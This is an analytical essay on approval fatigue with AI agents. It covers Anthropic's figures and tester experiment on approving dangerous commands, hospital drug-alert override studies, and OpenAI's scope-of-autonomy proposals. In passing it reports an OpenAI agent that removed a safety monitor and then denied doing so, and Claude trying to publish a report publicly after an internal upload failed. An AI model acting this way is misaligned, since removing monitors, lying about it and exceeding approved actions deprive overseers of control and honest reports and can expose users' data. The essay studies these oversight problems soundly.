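Anthropic published this figure to justify a change to its own product. In August 2026, it began replacing most approval requests with an automated check that allows actions that seem safe and blocks those that seem risky. Anthropic has an interest in showing that people review commands badly, because Claude can do more work when it doesn't have to wait for approval.

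A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve requests without reading them, because if 97% of commands are harmless and useful, a careful user should approve 97% of them. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks the rate is high enough to suggest that many users approve by reflex.

By contrast, it reports that users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents. They may read plans more carefully, but a plan also contains more to object to. Suppose a plan has 16 steps, and users have a 3% chance of objecting to each, independently of the others. They would then reject 39% of plans even if they paid no more attention to a plan than to a single command.

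Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off approval requests or told Claude to stop asking about a type of shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests off. This is better evidence that people find the requests a nuisance, although some of these users may be working in a test environment where mistakes do no damage.

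The best evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked most of the same commands, but Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands it would have blocked in this test, so the result doesn't show how well the check distinguishes dangerous commands from harmless ones.

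Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits *approval fatigue*, the habit of approving requests without reading them after seeing many. But fatigue within a session can't be the main problem, since testers failed to refuse about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have brought the habit from other work, failed to understand the commands, or cared less because the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw it after 50 requests may have clicked faster throughout.

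Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions with the automated check. However, users chose their own mode, and people doing risky work may have preferred to approve each action themselves.

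Whether approval requests save time depends heavily on the share of dangerous commands that people catch. Suppose, for illustration, that one command in a thousand is dangerous and would cause damage that takes ten hours to repair, and that each approval takes five seconds. A thousand approvals then take 83 minutes. If users catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, the requests save an average of 82 minutes of repairs and roughly break even. At the 17% rate from early in a session, they save 102 minutes, but at the later 5% rate they save only 30.

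If the assistant asks about only the hundred riskiest commands, including the dangerous one, the approvals take about eight minutes and users have time to spend longer on each. Asking less often could therefore catch more mistakes, as long as the assistant can tell which commands are risky.

### What hospitals learned from computer alerts

Hospitals had the same problem long before AI assistants. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software may warn that the patient is allergic to it or that it interacts with another drug. The doctor can usually override the alert. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a research review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts.

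Overriding an alert resembles approving a command, because in both cases the person continues with what they were doing. But hospital software shows an alert only when it detects a possible problem, while Claude Code could ask permission for ordinary actions. A 90% override rate is therefore more worrying than a 97% approval rate, unless most of the alerts are wrong.

Karen Nanji and colleagues studied about 157,000 medication alerts in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014). Clinicians overrode 53% of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of these overrides and judged about half appropriate, ranging from 92% for allergy alerts to 12% for advice about patients with kidney problems. A hospital could probably remove many of the allergy alerts with little harm, but clinicians should have followed most of the kidney advice they dismissed.

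The number of alerts seems to matter too. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Jessica Ancker and colleagues, 2017) found that primary-care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. Visits with many reminders may involve sicker patients and busier doctors, so the reminders may not have caused all of the drop in acceptance.

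Making an alert harder to dismiss can work, but it can also be dangerous. In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (2010), Brian Strom and colleagues tested an almost unavoidable alert against prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can make it cause dangerous bleeding. Clinicians responded as intended to 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. But four patients had to wait for treatment they needed, and the trial ended early. An assistant that refuses to continue until the user types a reason might cause similar delays.

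### Agreeing on limits once

The October 2025 Model Spec describes a scope of autonomy, which sets the assistant's limits in advance and is meant to avoid most small approval requests. OpenAI wants the scope to resolve the most important uncertainties about what the user wants and to give the assistant only the access it needs.

In one OpenAI example, a user asks for a trip from San Francisco to London on 15–18 March and tells the assistant to "go ahead and book everything". The assistant still proposes a $4,000 budget and other limits before booking, because the user hasn't said how much it may spend.

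Once the user agrees, the assistant can book a flight and a hotel without asking about each. If the only suitable hotel would bring the total to $4,300, it has to ask again before booking, even if it is almost certain that the user would agree. The user has good reason to read this request, because it comes only when something has departed from the plan.

The budget in the example is a firm number, but "I'll assume you prefer non-stop" could be a limit or just a preference. This leaves it unclear whether the assistant can book a flight with a stop if nonstop flights would exceed the budget. OpenAI says a scope should explain how to handle such trade-offs where they arise, so a better proposal might add "I'll accept one stop if it saves more than $500".

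A product's design can also set the scope of an approval. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user has turned on an option that applies code changes automatically, then asks the assistant to fix a memory leak. The assistant makes the change without asking, because the user has already agreed to that kind of edit.

OpenAI warns that too many trivial approval requests make users approve everything out of habit. It cites no evidence for this, but the decline among Anthropic's testers and the research on hospital reminders are consistent with the warning.

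With fewer approvals, more also depends on whether the assistant keeps to the agreement. OpenAI recommends recording each scope in a structured form, with entries such as the maximum cost and the permitted tools, so that other software can enforce it. Every scope also needs a time limit, and any other AI system the assistant delegates work to must follow the same scope. These precautions seem sensible given OpenAI's disclosure, mentioned in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A payment card with a $4,000 limit would protect the London traveller even if the assistant ignored its instructions.

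The October 2026 version of the Model Spec gives users more control over some of these protections. Mowshowitz notes that the rule on controlling side effects has moved from the root level to the user level, so users can now explicitly override it. He also reports a new statement that the model should not get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. Letting users relax a protection respects their choices, but the Claude Code figures suggest many will do so just to stop the interruptions.

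### Which remedies researchers have tested

The most obvious remedy is to ask fewer questions. Zheng and colleagues always asked two, so their experiment can't show whether asking one would leave people more alert or asking five would make them more careless. REVOIR asked fewer questions than other methods and maintained the quality of its answers, but its users were simulated and couldn't get tired. The hospital research is the best evidence that repetition matters to real people, but it is about warnings rather than questions about preferences.

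Developers can also offer concrete options. Each question in Zheng and colleagues' experiment had two options, listed with an advantage and a drawback of each. People rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness and mostly found that they took little effort. The experiment had no comparison with open questions, so these ratings can't show that the options helped.

Concrete options may add to the problem by narrowing what people think about. Someone deciding whether to fit a lock or hire an installer is not thinking about delivery dates. The assistant could put the dates in the options so that the user sees the deadline while choosing, as in "Fit it yourself when it arrives on Thursday, or have someone fit it on Friday". Nobody appears to have tested whether this makes errors easier to catch.

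Anthropic's figures give some support for asking people to approve plans instead of steps, but the comparison was not an experiment. A fair test would put the same dangerous action in a plan for some users and in a separate request for others, then count how many in each group caught it. The plan's length would matter, because people may skim a long one as patients skim consent forms. Flights from San Francisco to London normally land the next day, so the proposal to arrive on 15 March means leaving on the 14th. A traveller who meant to leave on the 15th could easily approve it without noticing.

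A plan also can't replace every later check, since a step may fail and the assistant may try something else. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public site. An engineer who had approved the upload would not have agreed to that. The automated check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

The assistant could also remind people to check the result. Zheng and colleagues suggest asking users to compare a proposed schedule with their requirements, but they haven't tested this. They cite earlier experiments in which making people think before accepting AI advice reduced their reliance on wrong answers, although people liked it less. A standard line such as "Please check this carefully" would probably soon become as easy to ignore as a repeated alert.

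A more useful reminder would put the facts next to the requirements, as in "Delivery: 14 days. Your deadline: 7 days." The user could then spot the conflict quickly, even if the assistant had missed it. This would take little effort for a few firm requirements, but users would skim a list of thirty.

Zheng and colleagues also suggest that the assistant could check its own work more thoroughly on topics it has asked about, because users are least likely to catch mistakes there. This is also untested, but it wouldn't take the user's attention. In the smart lock task, the assistant would recheck the delivery date after learning that the user wanted to fit the lock themselves, and choose a different lock if that one would arrive too late.
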